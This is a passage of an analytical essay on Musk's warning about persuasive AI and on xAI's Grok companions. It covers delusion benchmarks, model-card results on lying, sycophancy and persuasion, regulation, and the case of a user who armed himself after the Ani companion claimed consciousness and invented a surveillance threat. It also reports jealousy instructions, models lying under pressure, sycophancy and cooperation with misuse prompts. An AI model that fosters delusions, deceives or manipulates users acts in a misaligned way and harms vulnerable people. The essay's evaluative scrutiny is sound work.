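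The assessment also covered harm to children who had never used Grok. By early January 2026, people were sending the @grok account nearly 6,700 requests an hour to make sexually suggestive images or undress people in photographs. Some of the images showed children and teenagers. After a public backlash, xAI restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which Common Sense Media criticised because the company was now making money from the feature.

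The testers were looking for failures, so their results don't show how often an ordinary teenager would come across one. They also didn't measure whether any child became attached, distressed or deluded. But a safety setting for children should withstand deliberate attempts to get around it, because some children will try as hard as the testers did.

### How Grok answers delusional users

The conversations in *DelusionEval* came from 18 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. Moore and colleagues selected 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages each. After each user message, they gave the model being tested the real conversation so far and asked it for the next reply. They discarded that reply before continuing with the original conversation, so every model faced the same situations. Another model, GPT-5.1, judged whether each reply contained any of 16 behaviours,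 such as endorsing a delusion or telling the user that an idea had enormous significance. In a check against human judges, its answers matched the majority's 77.9% of the time.

In the original conversations, the chatbots showed delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the scored replies. Grok 4.20's rate was 70.0%, the smallest improvement of any model. The rate was 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Grok also had the highest rate of replies that facilitated harm, at 11.6%, almost the same as in the original conversations. Three versions of GPT-5.4 had no replies that facilitated harm.

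The researchers deliberately picked conversations that had gone wrong, so these percentages don't measure how often Grok encourages delusions in everyday use. This selection also makes every new model look like an improvement. Even GPT-4o scored only 50.3% when they reran it on the same excerpts. The comparison between models is more informative, and Grok did about 20 points worse than GPT-4o, which plaintiffs in several lawsuits say made users' delusions worse.

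xAI may have improved Grok since then. The test used a version of Grok 4.20 that answers without reasoning first, and Grok 4.6 is newer. But newer models were not reliably better than older ones in this test, and neither were larger ones, so an upgrade is no guarantee.

Model behaviour worsened in longer conversations. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before the excerpt, the rate at which the model failed to discourage self-harm by a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, each additional 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 points and relational behaviour by about 6. Regular users of a companion soon build up hundreds of messages, so tests with 20 messages may understate the risk to them.

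An earlier study by researchers at the City University of New York (CUNY) also found Grok especially prone to affirming delusions and elaborating on them, Futurism reports. That test was smaller, covering five models and a single simulated conversation. *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) also criticizes the CUNY script for being less controlled, because it adapted as the conversation went on, and for leaving out delusions about the AI itself. That omission matters for AI companions, because a user's false belief may well be that the companion is alive. Still, two groups using different methods both singled out Grok, so it is less likely that either result was a fluke.

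Some weaknesses are common to the whole industry. In the simulated conversations of *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), models did worst when the danger was indirect, and all of them did badly with a user who was gradually forming a cult. In another conversation, a lonely user asked to call the chatbot Bradley, after someone special. The model agreed and promised that the user could "always, always count on Bradley". The user's attachment and false belief grew together, and that reply encouraged both.

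How researchers connect to a model can also affect the result. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface with its API. With one type of delusional user, a grader praised GPT-4o in the chat interface for calming the user and recommending sleep and outside help. Through the API, GPT-4o gave instructions for dangerous rituals in the same type of scenario. Single conversations vary a lot, so this contrast may be partly luck. *DelusionEval* tested models through the API, so Grok could do better or worse in the app than it did in that test. Ani's instructions to be jealous and demand adoration probably don't make her responses safer.

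### People who became delusional while using Grok

The best-documented case involving Grok is that of Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in his fifties from Northern Ireland, who told his story to the BBC in 2026. He had downloaded the app out of curiosity, and after his cat died in August 2025 he began talking to Ani for up to five hours a day. "I was really, really upset and I live alone," he said, according to PC Gamer's account of the BBC report. He said the character "came across very, very kind".

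Ani told him that it had become conscious and that xAI was monitoring their conversations. It named real people and companies and said he was under surveillance. One night in mid-August it told him that people were coming to silence him and shut it down. He armed himself with a hammer and went outside at 3 a.m. to face them. Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading* reports that he also had a knife. Futurism reports that he had no history of psychosis.

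If this account is accurate, Ani introduced the surveillance story rather than just agreeing with a belief he already held. Other things may also have influenced him. Hiru News, which appears to reprint the BBC report, says a large drone hovered over his house for two weeks. He filmed it and gave the video to the BBC, and Ani told him it belonged to the surveillance company. Then his phone's passcode stopped working, which he said "absolutely fuelled everything that came next". He also smoked cannabis occasionally, and had recently cut back to have a clearer head.

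Any of these things could have contributed, as could grief and living alone. We can't know whether he would have become frightened that August without Ani. It seems unlikely that he would have come to believe a chatbot company was sending men to silence him if a chatbot hadn't told him so, but it is harder to say whether he would have avoided a breakdown altogether.

A second case suggests that users can come to believe Grok is alive without the companion characters. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a story first published in The Observer, describes Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England who started using Grok to research ways of earning money from home. By some point in spring 2025 he was convinced that it was alive. xAI did not launch Ani until that July, so her animated body and score can't have caused his belief.

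Hourican was one of 14 people in six countries who told the BBC that they had experienced delusions after using AI, and they had used a wide range of models, not only Grok. Opinion Dominion's *More cases of AI induced psychosis* (2026) quotes a passage saying that in every case the user had been drawn into a shared quest with the chatbot as the conversation moved further from reality. One of the 14, a ChatGPT user named Taka, was in hospital for two months. The similarities suggest that chatbots can lead different people into delusions in a similar way, although journalists may also have been more likely to notice cases that resembled one another.

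None of this evidence shows how common such delusions are. Asia Business Daily reports that a support group has collected 414 cases from 31 countries, but calculating a rate would also require the number of users. The group misses people who never contact it, and some of the cases it has collected may have had little to do with AI. Many millions of people use chatbots, and some of them would develop psychosis in any given year even if chatbots did not exist.

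Even a tiny rate could involve many people. Altman guessed a few hundredths of one per cent of users, or a few thousand people in every ten million. Psychiatrists could improve on such guesses by asking new patients with psychosis how much they had used chatbots before they fell ill, and comparing their answers with those of similar people who had stayed well. If the patients had used chatbots much more, and had started before their first symptoms, that would suggest chatbot use was a cause. The timing matters because people who are already becoming ill may sleep less, see fewer friends and spend more of the night talking to chatbots.

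## xAI's tests and safeguards against manipulation, and the law

Before releasing a model, xAI tests it for some manipulative behaviour, such as lying and flattery. For a time it also tested persuasion, but only with a simple word game against another AI. It publishes the results in model cards, which are developers' reports on how they tested a model and what risks they found. Neither the tests nor the laws that now apply to AI companions cover most of what makes Ani hard to leave.

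### Manipulation in xAI's risk framework

In August 2025, xAI published a risk framework, a document that sets out which dangers a developer looks for and what it will do about them (xAI, 2025). It covered two categories, malicious use and loss of control. Under the December 2025 version, which kept both categories, xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and lied less than half the time on a test called MASK (xAI, 2025). xAI planned to add more thresholds but had none for persuasion.

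xAI wrote that version to comply with a California law on the most advanced models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons, serious crime or a model that escapes control. A companion that left a million users a little more isolated would not qualify.

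xAI's current framework, which took effect on 30 June 2026, lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four main risk domains, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control (xAI, 2026). The framework has a subsection on how xAI addresses each of the other three, but none on manipulation. It also gives no threshold at which a model would count as too manipulative, and no longer includes the old limit on lying.

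xAI promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. It may also restrict features to trusted users, add controls for some customers or repeat the assessment. If it finds that leaving a system running would make a risk much more likely, it may shut the system down temporarily. These are sensible measures, but outsiders can't tell when xAI would have to take them over persuasion. The company refers to "risk tiers" and safety margins, so it may have an internal limit.

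The definition is also narrow. xAI is concerned with highly manipulative models "being misused" in ways that cause large-scale harm, which suggests a propagandist or a fraudster. A companion that works as designed isn't being misused in this sense, even if a lonely user can't give it up. Musk predicted that the systems themselves would overwhelm people, and his warning didn't mention misuse.

xAI took the term "harmful manipulation" from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and it cites the same code for its list of four domains. European rules therefore probably explain the new entry better than Musk's own fears do, although xAI had been testing persuasion since Grok 4.

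Google DeepMind has been more specific. In September 2025 it added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The term means a point at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. DeepMind said it would review the safety case for such a model before releasing it. Its definition also depends on misuse and contains no number, which leaves the company plenty of room for judgement, but critics can at least see what DeepMind has to judge correctly.

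### Does Grok lie under pressure?

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when it has a reason to. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains the procedure. A tester first asks the model a question in a situation where lying would be useful, such as acting as press officer for a company whose product has failed a safety test. The tester then finds out what the model believes in a separate conversation without that pressure. The model has lied if its beliefs are consistent and its first answer contradicts them.

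MASK measures honesty, not accuracy, so a false statement that matches the model's beliefs doesn't count as a lie. MASK can also overstate the honesty of a model whose beliefs keep changing, because the model has no consistent belief for its statements to contradict.

The table gives xAI's results for MASK and for two other tests, one of sycophancy and one of persuasion. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the model when it reasons before answering and the second for when it doesn't.

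| Model | Lies on MASK | Sycophancy | MakeMeSay wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 43% | 7% | 12% |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | 47% / 63% | 10% / 13% | 12% |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 49% / 46% | 19% / 23% | 0% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 27% | 4% | 8% |
| Grok 4.5 (July 2026) | 0.67%, revised test | 0.01%, internal test | not reported |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 1.90%, revised test | 0.04%, internal test | not reported |

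A limit of one lie in two questions was generous, but xAI still released models that exceeded it, including Grok 4 Fast without reasoning. Another was Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied 71.9% of the time, according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong. A programming tool has fewer chances to mislead the public than a general-purpose model like Grok 4 Fast.

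xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that a short instruction to answer truthfully and not mislead the user cut the rate of this lying from 47% to 21% with reasoning, and from 63% to 54% without it. xAI writes in one passage that it had deployed an honesty instruction, but in another that the deployed prompt contained no explicit instruction against deception. It recommended that developers add one if truthfulness was especially important to them.

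The fall to below 2% in 2026 may partly reflect a change in the test. xAI's revised version, MASK-Rectified, no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. This is a fair correction, since lines spoken in a role aren't sincere claims. But the cards don't give an older model's score on the revised test, so we can't tell how much of the fall comes from greater honesty. The earlier improvement to 27% is also uncertain, because xAI gave Grok 4.20 a modified set of questions and compared the result with Grok 4's original 43%.

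The test is least informative about companions because it excludes role-play, and Ani is always playing a role. Adam Hourican believed Ani's claim that she had become conscious, but a grader might have treated it as fiction.

xAI also changed how it uses the result. In xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, it describes the lying rate as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The rate nearly tripled in the next version, though from a very low level. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a correction to the MASK result that the company made five days after first publishing the card.

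### Flattery and delusion

In xAI's main sycophancy test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer. For example, the user might ask which element sodium bicarbonate contains besides sodium, carbon and oxygen, and add that it might be nitrogen. The correct answer is hydrogen, but a sycophantic model says nitrogen to agree with the user. xAI has scored the test in different ways, so small differences in score between versions mean little.

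Grok 4.1, which xAI had promoted for emotional conversation, was roughly three times as sycophantic as Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be less sycophantic reduced its sycophancy. Both can be true if an early version of Grok 4.1 was even more sycophantic. The work on the model's personality may have made it more likely to agree with users, although xAI also changed other things between the two models.

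xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) adds a test that resembles ordinary conversation more closely. xAI took questions from real users, such as what Grok thought of UFO sightings, and wrote two versions of each. In one the user believed that aliens were real, and in the other the user believed they weren't. Grok 4.20 gave substantially different answers in 35% of the pairs, almost the same as Grok 4's 36%. When several copies of the model worked together, the figure was 38%.

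Grok had become better at resisting a wrong answer in a chemistry quiz, but it still adjusted its answers on disputed subjects to suit people's beliefs, which fits Timoneda's finding about climate sceptics. A third of pairs is a lot for a chatbot that Musk calls maximally truth-seeking, although some adjustment is harmless because a believer and a sceptic may need different explanations.

xAI left this measure out of the next two cards. For Grok 4.5 it reported a related one, a 20.4% rate of "epistemic bias", which covers slanted framing and opinions where the model should stay neutral. The Grok 4.6 card doesn't include that either. Its sycophancy score of 0.04% is for resisting a user's wrong answers, so it doesn't show that the model has stopped telling people what they want to hear.

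xAI's results on delusion are also much better than those of outside researchers. In an automated audit, Grok 4.20 validated users' delusions at a rate of 2%, compared with 4% for Grok 4 and 8% for Grok 4.1. Yet the same model did badly in *DelusionEval*. The results don't necessarily conflict. xAI's auditing tool invented its scenarios, while Moore and colleagues used real conversations that had already gone badly wrong. Theirs is the better guide to how Grok treats someone who is already deluded, which is when a good reply matters most.

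### A word game as a test of persuasion

xAI writes in the Grok 4.20 card that models "superhuman at manipulating the beliefs of humans" could spread disinformation on a large scale or damage society's ability to work out what is true. This danger is close to the one Musk warned about. xAI tested for it using MakeMeSay, a game devised by OpenAI.

The model under test has to get another model to use a secret codeword within 15 turns, without using the word itself. For example, a question about what to pack for a week in Scotland might elicit the word "umbrella". The tested model loses if its partner guesses the codeword or never uses it. xAI used Grok 3 Mini as the partner, with reasoning turned off. xAI switches off the safeguards for this test, so a low score should reflect what the tested model can do rather than a refusal to take part.

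Grok 4 won 12% of its games, or 13% according to later model cards. Grok 4.1 won none, and Grok 4.20 won 8%. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 posed no significant risk from advanced persuasion, because it had done badly on a "particularly simple" test.

That reasoning assumes MakeMeSay is an easy version of changing someone's mind. But a player has to hide what it wants, while the chatbots in the persuasion experiments mostly argued openly. A model might therefore do badly at MakeMeSay and still be persuasive. Grok 4.20 was one of the six models that together out-persuaded elite debaters.

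The partner is also a small AI model with no grief, loneliness or memory of earlier conversations with the player. It could be easier or harder to steer than a person, and the cards contain no comparison. They also don't give the number of games, so an increase from 0% to 8% could be partly due to chance.

A high score would have been more informative, because a model that could reliably steer another without detection might also be able to manipulate AI systems that people use to supervise it. A low score is mildly reassuring about that kind of covert steering, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the model persuades people through open argument, and none about whether someone will fall in love with an AI companion.

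In the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI called persuasiveness "dual-use" because the same quality makes a model more engaging and better able to manipulate people's behaviour. Reducing it could therefore make the product less attractive, which gives a company that wants longer conversations a reason not to reduce it.

xAI released Grok 4.5 and 4.6 after manipulation had become one of its four main risk domains, yet neither card includes a persuasion test. The company may have run one privately. When it released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026, it announced new safeguards against malicious biology research and hacking, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. It claimed record results on two benchmarks, one of which, HackerBench, is its own.

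### The companions are missing from the tests

None of the six model cards reports a test of Ani or any other companion. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with its ordinary production prompt, not the one that tells Ani to be jealous. xAI released Grok 4.6 to programmers and office workers first and planned to add it to the consumer apps later, so the scores in its model card didn't describe the model that app users were talking to when xAI published the card.

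A system prompt can undo a model's good behaviour. When xAI's auditors gave Grok 4.20 system prompts that encouraged misuse, it cooperated 32% of the time, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI says this is a side effect of making the model better at following system prompts. The same improvement would probably make a companion like Ani better at following an instruction to be possessive, so a model upgrade could make her harder to leave even if nobody changed her character instructions.

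xAI could find out fairly cheaply. It has the prompts, the voices and the stored histories, so it could repeat its sycophancy and delusion tests on Ani after a simulated month of daily conversation. It could also have its simulated user say goodbye and record what she does.

The cards also cover self-harm, a danger that matters for companion users. In xAI's test, which includes some longer conversations, a model fails if it helps with self-harm or if it refuses without directing the user to support. Grok 4.5 failed 0.5% of the time and Grok 4.6 failed 0.84%. Both rates are low, although Grok 4.6 did slightly worse. xAI doesn't report results for a companion playing a jealous girlfriend.

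### Companion laws in California and New York

California's companion-chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations, which closely describes Ani. Operators must make clear that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also have a published procedure for handling users' suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

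The law gives more protection to users whom the operator knows to be minors. The operator must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break, and must take reasonable steps to keep it from showing them sexually explicit images. Because these duties depend on what the operator knows, a company that avoids finding out which users are children may owe them to fewer children. Grok's age checks were weak, and Common Sense Media found that it also didn't look for signs of a user's age in conversation.

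New York's law, in force since November 2025, protects adults as well. Operators must tell all users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. They must also have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

These reminders might help someone who has lost track of time or of what they are talking to. They would do less for a person who knows that a companion is software and loves it anyway. They might not have helped Hourican either, even if he had lived in New York, because he believed that Ani was a conscious AI, and a notice that she wasn't human wouldn't have contradicted that.

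Neither law bans jealousy, relationship levels or streaks. An early draft of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other encouragement to use a companion more, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. Ani could therefore still swear at Carlos for putting his wife first, even if he got every notice the law requires.

A narrower law might have been easier to enforce than a ban on emotional manipulation, which would be hard to define. Legislators could, for example, require a companion to accept a goodbye the first time a user says it, or to let users turn off its jealousy and notifications. These rules would protect users' ability to stop without restricting the fiction.

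### Federal and European rules

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered xAI and six other companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children and teenagers before and after release. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. xAI doesn't have to change Ani under the order, but it must answer questions that its model cards don't answer.

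State attorneys general have also written to 13 companies, including xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, to express "serious concerns" about sycophantic AI. The letter makes it harder for a company to claim later that it didn't know of the problem, though it creates no new duty.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by banning some manipulation outright. Since February 2025, Article 5 has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's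 worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Regulators could use Ani's leaked instructions as evidence of a deliberate technique. They wouldn't have to prove that xAI wanted to distort anyone's behaviour, because the Act also covers techniques that have this effect. Significant harm would be harder to prove. Paying for another month's subscription probably isn't enough, but a breakdown or a lost job could be, if regulators could show that the companion had caused it. The ban on exploiting weaknesses might not protect an adult who is only lonely, but it clearly could protect a child because of their age.

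When SpaceX filed to sell shares to the public, it disclosed that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could expose it to regulatory and reputational risks, according to Gizmodo's *MechaHitler Is SpaceX's Problem Now*. The company also mentioned explicit content, misinformation and "deceptive outputs". The disclosure shows that SpaceX's management had considered the risks of Grok's more provocative settings, but it isn't an admission of wrongdoing, since companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits.

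### New Mexico's suit

New Mexico has sued Musk and his companies over sexual images of children, alleging that they ignored warnings from staff. The case isn't about persuasion, but it is relevant because safeguards against manipulation won't work if managers don't act on problems that employees find. In its December 2025 framework, xAI promised that staff could report breaches of the framework anonymously and without retaliation. In the current one, it lists employees' concerns among the ways it learns of serious incidents.

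xAI workers told Business Insider that they had found AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Their accounts make it plausible that staff knew enough to warn managers, but don't establish that anyone ignored a warning. xAI's child-safety scores don't settle this either. Grok 4.6 complied with none of the prohibited requests in xAI's test, but it produces text, so the result doesn't cover the company's image generator.

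## Whether the warning and the products contradict each other

Musk warned that AI would overwhelm people, and his company sells AI companions that it designed to make people attached. Put as an argument, the charge against him has four premises:

1. Musk believes that AI will overpower many people's judgement.
2. He controls products that xAI built to win people's trust and affection.
3. Someone who believed the first would restrain the second.
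4. Musk hasn't restrained them.

The critic concludes either that the warning is insincere or that Musk is acting irresponsibly, and each conclusion needs a different version of the third premise. The charge of insincerity requires that people with such a belief actually hold back, while the charge of irresponsibility requires only that they ought to. The second version is easier to defend, because people often act against beliefs they sincerely hold. A smoker who says that cigarettes kill usually means it. The owner of a cigarette company might mean it too, but his customers would still have reason to ask why he sells cigarettes.

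Musk's post and xAI's products do not logically contradict each other. It can be true both that "AI will one-shot many people" and that xAI sells Ani, a jealous virtual girlfriend. If the warning is right, products like Ani are roughly what one would expect to see on the way to that outcome. The dispute is about Musk's motives and duties.

### Who connected the post with Grok

Hardly any commentary on the October post mentioned Grok. The clear exception was an article by the Chinese technology outlet AI Era (新智元). 中华网 carried a shortened version, *马斯克：人类将被AI“一击拿下” 认知劫持的威胁* (roughly, "Musk: AI will take humans down in one blow; the threat of cognitive hijacking"). AI Era compared the warning with that day's promotion of Grok Bot and Musk's own recommendation, "Hire Grok today, you'll never regret it" (roughly translated from the Chinese). It called his behaviour "seemingly contradictory" and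 attributed it to ambition.

AI Era also proposed a mechanism, which Musk had not done. It said a superintelligence would draw on everything humans have recorded about history and psychology, work out a person's weaknesses, mood and values within a second, and then present a view in exactly the right tone. One deep conversation, it said, would be enough to make the person switch sides willingly. This is a guess, and the evidence so far is against part of it, since tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point in the British persuasion experiments.

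People used to have to unlock their iPhone, find the Grok app and type, and they could give up at any step. With Grok Bot on the Action Button, they press once and talk, so xAI can increase its influence without improving the model.

Other outlets treated the post as a general warning about AI. The Russian government's newspaper, Rossiyskaya Gazeta, translated the slang correctly and then discussed an article in the medical journal The Lancet that lists AI among 17 main threats to humanity. The AI dangers it cited from the article were biological weapons, the spread of AI through critical social infrastructure (with political deepfakes as one result), and loss of control. The newspaper didn't mention Grok or xAI. EconoTimes introduced Musk as the chief executive of Tesla.

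International Business Times UK came a little closer by calling him "xAI's founder" in a subheading, but it criticized him for giving "no evidence these systems exist". That is true, though a forecast only requires some reason to think the systems are coming and would have the power he describes, which Musk didn't offer either.

Guillaume Verdon, who posts on X as Beff Jezos and helped found a movement for faster AI development called effective accelerationism, replied that people need a personal AI to filter what reaches their minds. Such a filter might help, since people in the experiments could barely tell when a chatbot was making things up, and a second AI could check its claims. But a filter that reads everything a person reads and decides what reaches them would also be very well placed to persuade them. Verdon's answer works only if the filter's maker gains nothing from the user's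 attention or opinions. xAI would be a poor choice to make one, because it once promoted "user active seconds" as a measure of success.

Specialist writers on AI seem to have paid the post little attention. Zvi Mowshowitz's long weekly newsletter covers much of what AI executives say. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published ten days after the post, lists 38 topics, and no heading refers to the post. He may have covered it the week before or mentioned it in passing. The post is a one-sentence prediction with no supporting argument, so it gives critics little to respond to.

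Grimes's November criticism was about Claudia, the AI-generated singer, not Grok or the October post, but it is relevant because she argued that Musk has a duty to society. Landymore quotes her as saying that Musk "could and should step into the role and confront his responsibility to society", meaning the role of an "unelected king". Musk replied, "I don't want to be king and Starship has the Mandate of Heaven." The reply is funny but avoids the point, because he can refuse to be king and still be responsible for what his company sells. Landymore mocked both of them, noting that each had boasted of having AI psychosis and that Grimes hardly seemed the saner of the two, which may be fair comment on the exchange but doesn't answer her criticism.

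### Does Musk believe it?

Musk was warning about AI long before he had a chatbot. In August 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing more to do. That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that developing AI was like summoning a demon. *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) used the line as a quote of the day almost twelve years later.

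According to TIME (2026), Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 because he worried that Google would develop powerful AI and that other billionaires would control it.

The sequence of events in 2023 looks worse for him. In March he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. One of the letter's questions was whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and untruth. Musk had registered xAI as a company in Nevada about two weeks before the letter's date. He announced it publicly in July, and the first version of Grok appeared in November.

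Musk didn't break the terms of the letter, since the first Grok was weaker than GPT-4 by xAI's own figures and came out after the six months had passed. But a pause for the leading companies would have helped a newcomer like xAI. He may have wanted the pause for safety and also seen the advantage, and nothing in the record distinguishes the two motives.

Musk's support for SB 1047, a California bill, in 2024 is better evidence of sincerity, because the law could have cost him money and he had no need to back it if he was only pretending to worry. It would have made developers of the largest models test them for catastrophic risks, and would probably have covered xAI. OpenAI opposed the bill. Musk said that, all things considered, the state should probably pass it. The governor vetoed it.

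All of this shows that he thinks AI is dangerous, but the first premise requires more, since he might fear killer robots and not give much thought to persuasion. The best evidence for the premise is that he made much the same prediction about the human limbic system in August 2025 and again a month after the October post, when no one was pressing him to. So the first premise is probably true, though it is unclear how firmly he holds the belief.

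### Marketing, joke or fatalism

A cynical reading is that the warning was an advertisement, since investors who hear a company's owner call its kind of technology irresistible may take away only that it will be powerful. People have made this complaint about his rivals too. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that some of its models had hacked a start-up during a security test, some observers pointed out that the company was preparing to sell shares and had a commercial reason to stress how capable its models were. The summary of Unsupervised Learning's *AI Vibe Check*, a podcast for technology investors, mentions supporters of Anthropic who wondered whether the safety case for restricting its Fable model was "masking competitive positioning".

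The reading fits Musk's post less well. Hacking ability appeals to customers who expect to use it or defend against it, but Musk was addressing the people whom super-persuasive AI would persuade. Anyone who took him seriously would have a reason to talk to chatbots less. The post might attract an advertiser or a political campaign, but it is a strange pitch to a lonely person who might pay $30 a month for Ani. Musk also didn't mention a product in the post.

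Musk's warning may have been partly a joke. He wrote it in gaming slang late on a Sunday night, California time, and his remarks about his own "psychosis" earlier that month were at least half comic. But people joke about things they believe, and he has made the prediction too often for it to be only a joke.

Musk's warning and xAI's products fit together best if he is fatalistic about AI. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, five days before xAI launched Ani, he said it was somewhat unnerving to have an intelligence far superior to our own and asked, "Will this be bad or good for humanity?", as Fortune (2025) reported. He thought it would most likely be good, but added that even if it wasn't, he had somewhat reconciled himself to that and would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

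A year later, he told Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, that he still worried about AI but that his "philosophical conclusion" was now optimism. The News International used the phrase "Enjoy the ride" in its headline and quoted him as saying "look on the bright side". When asked about competition from OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "It just seems like all roads lead to acceleration of AI." He supposed one could be sad about that or "join the club".

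In 2014 Musk hoped humans would escape the fate of being a bootloader. By early October 2026, two weeks before the warning, he was describing it as a possible success, though he still expressed concern about safety, International Business Times UK reported. *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*, a short item published in early December by Radar Digital, a minor outlet, reports that he compared humanity's future to that of small groups of chimpanzees.

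If Musk thinks super-persuasive AI is coming whatever anyone does, his October post was not a call to action. That would explain why it contained no advice and how he could post it during an ordinary week of selling Grok. A fatalist can be sincere and still change nothing, so the charge of insincerity would be much weaker.

Perhaps no single person can decide whether superintelligence arrives, but Musk's fatalism doesn't excuse xAI's product decisions. xAI controls whether its Ani character flies into a rage when a married man wants to stop having sexual conversations with it, and Musk could have that changed by the end of the week.

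### The value of including himself

Musk's defenders can point to the end of his post, where he wrote "and I might be one of them". Powerful people who warn the public about manipulation usually leave themselves out. Musk included himself, though he had nothing obvious to gain by it. I think that deserves some credit, even from people who dislike him.

But if a persuasive AI could win Musk over, as he admits, it could also influence how Grok behaves and what the company tests it for, because he has unusually direct control over Grok. He didn't draw this conclusion himself. It gives the company good reason to set up checks that don't depend on his judgement, such as outside auditors who can delay a release, or a rule that he can't change a companion's character alone. Without such checks, the public learns from his admission only that he may fail them.

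The warning is also candid about the future, but users who wanted to protect themselves in October 2026 would have learned more from a plain account of how the relationship levels work and what Ani was instructed to do.

### Are today's companions what he warned about?

The second premise is the least controversial. Musk controls xAI in law and in practice, and xAI's instructions to the companions show that it wanted users to become attached. The premise is weaker for Grok Bot, which has no relationship score.

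The natural reply is that Musk was talking about superintelligence, and Ani isn't one. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, offers a way to make this distinction by sorting persuasive ability into tiers. In ascending order, these are the median human, the median professional at their own job, peak human ability, such as Bill Clinton's in a face-to-face political discussion, and superhuman persuasion. Linch thinks that present systems beat professionals in laboratory conditions but probably not in the real world, and that people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability in mathematics or hacking.

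Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, published on the forum LessWrong a month after Musk's post. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can buy access to models that out-argue champion debaters. Tadepalli argues that if that ability carried over to real life, we should be able to see it working by now, and we can't. Neither writer was replying to Musk in these passages, but together their arguments give his defenders a decent case. On this view, Musk can consistently sell Ani while fearing superintelligence, because Ani is far less dangerous.

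Tadepalli's evidence applies best to public persuasion, such as elections, where a large effect should show up in votes or polls. A man who spends five hours a day with a companion leaves hardly any trace for outsiders to find, so the lack of visible effects is weaker evidence about attachment, which is probably what Musk had in mind. Linch's own definition of persuasion includes relationship-building and changing people's emotional states to get them to do something. A companion that pleads with its user to stay is attempting persuasion in this sense, whatever the tier.

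Today's products may also be getting closer to the kind Musk warned about. Tadepalli cites a 2025 analysis that pooled seven studies and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average, whereas the newest models beat human experts in live text conversation. Part of that difference comes from the kind of conversation tested, but a defence that depends on current models being weak probably won't last long.

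The fireworks comparison also fails here because a firework can't become a nuclear weapon after it is sold, whereas xAI replaces the model behind its products every few months. When it does, a companion's users keep their shared history with the character and their affection for it. If xAI ever builds the superintelligence that Musk predicts, it could reach these users through a character they already love and talk to every night, even if the current product isn't dangerous.

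Some of the harm also doesn't require superhuman ability. Adam Hourican went out at 3 a.m. with a hammer after talking to a model that nobody would call superintelligent. So the reply is a good answer to the claim that Musk's warning describes Ani, but a weak one to the claim that he should be more careful with her.

### Would a believer hold back?

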